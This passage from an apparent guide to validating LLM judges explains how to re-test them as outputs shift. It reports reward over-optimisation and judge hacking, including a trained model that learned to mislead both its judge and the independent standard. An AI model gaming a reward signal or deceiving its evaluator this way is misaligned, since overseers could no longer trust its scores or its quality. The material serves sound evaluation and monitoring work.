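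If agreement is still low after that, the plan should classify the judge as "not tested" and treat this like any other failed control. The team can then rewrite the criterion, choose different raters or include a wider range of outputs, and repeat the comparison on new items.

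## Testing again when the judge is used for training or selection

When a judge passes the comparison with people, it has been tested on only one sample of outputs. If a team then uses its scores to train a model, or to pick the best of many candidates, the outputs shift towards whatever raises the score. The original sample contained few outputs like these, so the validation no longer applies, even if the judge stays the same.

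*PromptOps* (2026) uses the term judge drift for any loss of agreement between an unchanged judge and the human standard it is meant to follow. New user behaviour, new company policies or a different mix of cases can cause it. Training and selection are more dangerous causes because they favour the outputs that the judge overrates.

### What selection does to a mixed score

For example, the polish judges in the earlier model give a score of 0.3Q + 0.8S + noise, where Q is accuracy and S is polish. If a system writes many candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the winner's accuracy is on average 0.3 times its score and its polish is 0.8 times its score, so polish rises 2.7 times as fast as accuracy.

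Accuracy still rises, but too much polish may also do harm. Suppose readers dislike both rough and overworked prose, so that the quality they care about is Q − 0.1S². The table shows the winner's average relative to a single unselected answer, in standard deviations.

| Candidates | Score | Polish | Accuracy | Quality, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
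| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.08 | 1.16 | 0.26 |

The original validation would not have revealed the penalty, which lowers the judge's correlation with quality only from 0.300 to 0.297 in unselected answers. Among winners from 1,000 candidates, the correlation is about −0.04. Most of that drop would occur without the penalty, because the winners' scores are so close together that the correlation would still fall to 0.11. A lower correlation on selected outputs therefore doesn't by itself show that selection has done harm. The team also has to check whether people think the selected outputs are better.

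### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. Smaller reward models learned from its preferences, and the researchers optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed

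gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's. α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly it shrinks as d grows. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gain is gone. In the table above, d is almost proportional to the winning score, so the last column has nearly the same shape. For reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn higher scores, the formula was d(α − β log d).

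Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. They point out that simple random error in the reward model would slow the gains but never reverse them. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. The fall was smaller with larger reward models. They calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with fresh labels and a new reward model each time, would add βd log k to the final gold score, but they did not test this.

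The number of labels used to train the reward model also affects how far a team can safely optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence the team allows. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation can add little. Picking the best of n answers uses a K of roughly log n, so ten times as many labels support choosing from at most about ten times as many answers. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predicted dependence on M. A reward model again stood in for people as the gold standard, so neither study measured how far that standard departs from human judgment.

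### What happens when a judge supplies the reward

Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can check a judge used in training against those answers instead of a stand-in for human judgment. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics, with rewards from LLM judges that received the problem and solution but not the correct answer. The judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 model-judge pairings where Wang recorded this, but average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings. The table covers the smaller model, which solved 33% of new problems before this training.

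| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Problems solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45%, 99% | 9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27%, 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28%, 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27%, 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16%, 47% | 33% |

AUC is the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Judges with a higher AUC in the original validation generally stayed more reliable after training. But Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B started almost level and ended ten points apart, and even the best judge accepted wrong answers three times as often after training as before.

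Wang also trained both models with rewards for answers that were actually correct. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5 points, but the smaller one showed no detectable gain, so the judges don't explain its failure to improve. The judges probably did cause its drops in accuracy, since it still solved 32% of problems when the rewards were accurate. All these models are small, and stronger judges may take longer to exploit.

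Reasoning judges, which work through an answer before scoring it, do better on standard benchmarks than judges that don't. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether this advantage carries over to training. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, was the independent standard and scored answers from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 judges learned to reproduce its scores, and some also learned from its written reasoning. The researchers used these judges to train language models for up to 1,200 steps, then had both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b score the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

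Most of the trained models came close to the maximum of 9 from their own judges. The standard's scores varied much more.

| Training judge | Agreement with the standard (alpha) | Standard's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria | 0.897 | Similar decline |
| 8B, reasoning, learned from scores only | 0.860 | Similar decline |
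| 4B, reasoning, learned from the standard's reasoning | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, learned from the standard's reasoning | 0.893 | Kept rising |

Agreement on a fixed set of answers did not predict the outcome. Two judges with agreement of 0.860 and 0.859 led to opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement was among the failures.

The rising scores were not a real success either. When the researchers read 100 outputs from a Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that the model had learned to mislead both its own judge and the standard. It also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark. The standard was independent only in that it gave no rewards during training. The judge had learned from the standard's reasoning and may have inherited its errors. A second LLM judge is therefore a poor substitute for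 people when a team re-tests the first one.

A judge's score can lose its validity without any training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports similar failures in live systems where a program repeatedly rewrote prompts to raise a judge's scores.

### When the models being judged are newer

A validation can also go out of date because the judged models improve, even if nobody optimised them against the judge. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, presented at the ICLR conference, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained nine judges by applying three training methods to each of three base models. Each judge was shown two answers from the same model, in both orders, and had to choose the correct one. On a set of competition-style mathematics problems, the older models answered 17–26% of questions correctly and the newer ones 42–50%.

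All nine judges trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Of the nine judges trained on newer answers, eight did worse on older ones. A mismatch between the training and test answers explains both results better than newer answers being harder to judge.

Retraining on the newer models' answers raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Singh and colleagues also tried continuing to train the old judges on newer answers, which takes less compute. This worked about as well as training from scratch for two of the three judges they tried it on, and recovered about half of the benefit for the third.

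Judges lost even more accuracy when the questions were new. In 17 of 18 comparisons, they were 2.1 to 10.2 points less accurate on questions absent from their training than on new answers to familiar questions. A re-test that pairs old questions with new answers could therefore miss much of the decline.

### Fresh samples and a fixed audit set

For each re-test, the team draws new items at random from current outputs and has people rate them blind, as in the original validation. If the judge's scores have guided training, some comparisons should pair outputs from before and after that training, as the materials researchers did with crystals from their unsteered and steered systems. These comparisons can show whether quality rose with the judge's scores.

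The team also needs a fixed audit set. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends setting aside items with human labels before monitoring starts and never using them for calibration. Because those items and labels don't change, any shift in scores on them must come from the judge, for example after a provider's update. Comparing results on this set with those on the other sample helps to locate the problem.

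| Agreement on the fixed set | Agreement on fresh outputs | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Falls | The outputs have changed, or the raters' standards have |
| Falls | Falls | The judge has changed, and perhaps the outputs too |
| Falls | Steady | The judge has changed in ways that matter little for current outputs |

The team can check whether the raters' standards have changed by asking current raters to relabel some of the fixed items. Nobody should tune the judge on the fixed items, as with the original test set.

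Raters should also work without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a live system in which a person and the judge label each sampled conversation independently. If they disagree, a second reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. This is a sensible way to produce final labels, but the team should use the first person's labels to measure the judge's accuracy. Like the physician's second review of the clinical facts, this second review covers only disagreements, so it can only move labels towards the judge.

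The re-test should have the judge make the same kind of decision it makes in real use. The video verifiers, for instance, looked very different when they had to choose among five answers. Landesberg's judge gave tied scores to 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt, which left many choices to chance. On a separate set of pairs, scoring the responses one at a time captured 21% of the possible gain from choosing the better one, and asking the judge to compare them directly captured 61%. The team would learn little about how well the judge makes direct comparisons by re-testing its separate scores.

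### Two companies' accounts of their own systems

Netflix uses a language model to explain in one sentence why it recommends a film or series, and LLM judges to block bad explanations. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how people check the judges. Netflix also presented the system on its technology blog on 14 October 2026.

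Each week of the trial, people re-scored about 300 explanations. The sample included explanations that the judges had passed at once, passed after revision or rejected, with extra weight on newer titles. At least three raters labelled each one, and the majority label counted as correct. Netflix compared each judge and each rater with that label. A judge that scored more than two standard deviations below the average rater would trigger an alert. Netflix would then revise the judge's criteria, have a person approve the new version and keep the old one in case it needed to revert.

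The threshold moves with the raters' scores so that the judge isn't penalized for a hard week, but it can fall too far when those scores are spread out. If three raters catch 86%, 85% and 84% of the bad explanations, the judge must catch at least 83%. If they catch 95%, 90% and 70%, the judge needs only 59%, even though the raters' average is the same. Adding a fixed minimum would prevent a poor judge from passing just because one rater did badly that week.

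No alert occurred in the five-week trial, so Netflix hasn't yet tested its response to one in live use. But in the weekly reading, reviewers found explanations that met every criterion but were confusing, and comparisons between stand-up specials that shared labels but came from very different cultures. Agreement figures alone might not have revealed either problem.

Christodoulou and Wheadon's *The black box of AI assessment* reviews the first year of AI judging at No More Marking, a company that assesses school writing. The AI judges agree with people on 82–83% of comparisons between pieces of writing, while two people agree on about 85%. AI makes 90% of the judgments and people make the rest, so that people see every piece twice. Christodoulou also reads the largest disagreements and reports that most come from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

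She has not found a systematic way to trick the judges, but this is weak reassurance because training often exploits faults that nobody thought to look for, and thousands of pupils and teachers could do the same. Christodoulou and Wheadon list this as work still to do. They write that if an AI judge rewarded long-windedness, teachers would eventually teach pupils to be long-winded. Measuring agreement before schools adapt can't rule that out.

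Both accounts come from people describing their employers' systems, and neither includes an outside audit. They are better evidence that regular human checks are practical than that these judges are accurate.

### Triggers, cost and frequency

The plan should state in advance what would lead the team to withdraw the judge. For the magazine's judge, the triggers might be:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
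| The provider updates the model, or the team changes the prompt | Run the fixed set before using any new scores |
| Agreement on fresh excerpts falls below the original pass bar | Suspend the judge and test a larger sample |
| Scores keep rising, but blinded readers don't prefer the newer excerpts | Stop training and return to the last version readers preferred |
| Readers repeatedly find a fault that the judge passes | Revise the criterion and validate the judge again on new items |

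Retesting mainly requires people's time. Netflix's routine takes at least 900 ratings a week, or 15 hours if each takes a minute. The number of items needed depends mostly on how small a decline the team wants to detect. Suppose the magazine's judge originally agreed with readers on 70% of pairs, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Agreement falls to | Pairs needed | Reading time, with 19 readers per pair and 2 minutes each |
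|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 35 | 22 hours |
| 60% | About 136 | 86 hours |
| 65% | About 534 | 338 hours |

A small regular check can therefore catch a collapse, and the team can run the larger test only when a trigger occurs. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for how many human ratings a team needs when the judge scores every item and people rate only a sample.

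How often to test again depends on how fast the outputs change. For a judge in a stable setting, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests periodic checks, such as every quarter, plus a check whenever the model or its settings change. That schedule is far too slow for training. In Wang's experiments with the smaller model, it took only 19 steps before the weakest judges were accepting about half of the wrong answers they would once have rejected, and about 190 steps before the best judge was. Early checks don't cover later training either, because some of the scores that misled the standard used by Liu and colleagues rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps.

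A training team could therefore re-test the judge after 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps, continuing to double the step count, and again before release. For best-of-n selection, it could re-test each time the number of candidates grows tenfold.

Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a year of weekly checks has a 93% chance of at least one. If the team confirms each alarm with a second sample before withdrawing the judge, the chance of a mistaken withdrawal falls to about 12%. But a judge that has declined must then fail twice before it is withdrawn, so the second sample should be larger than the first.
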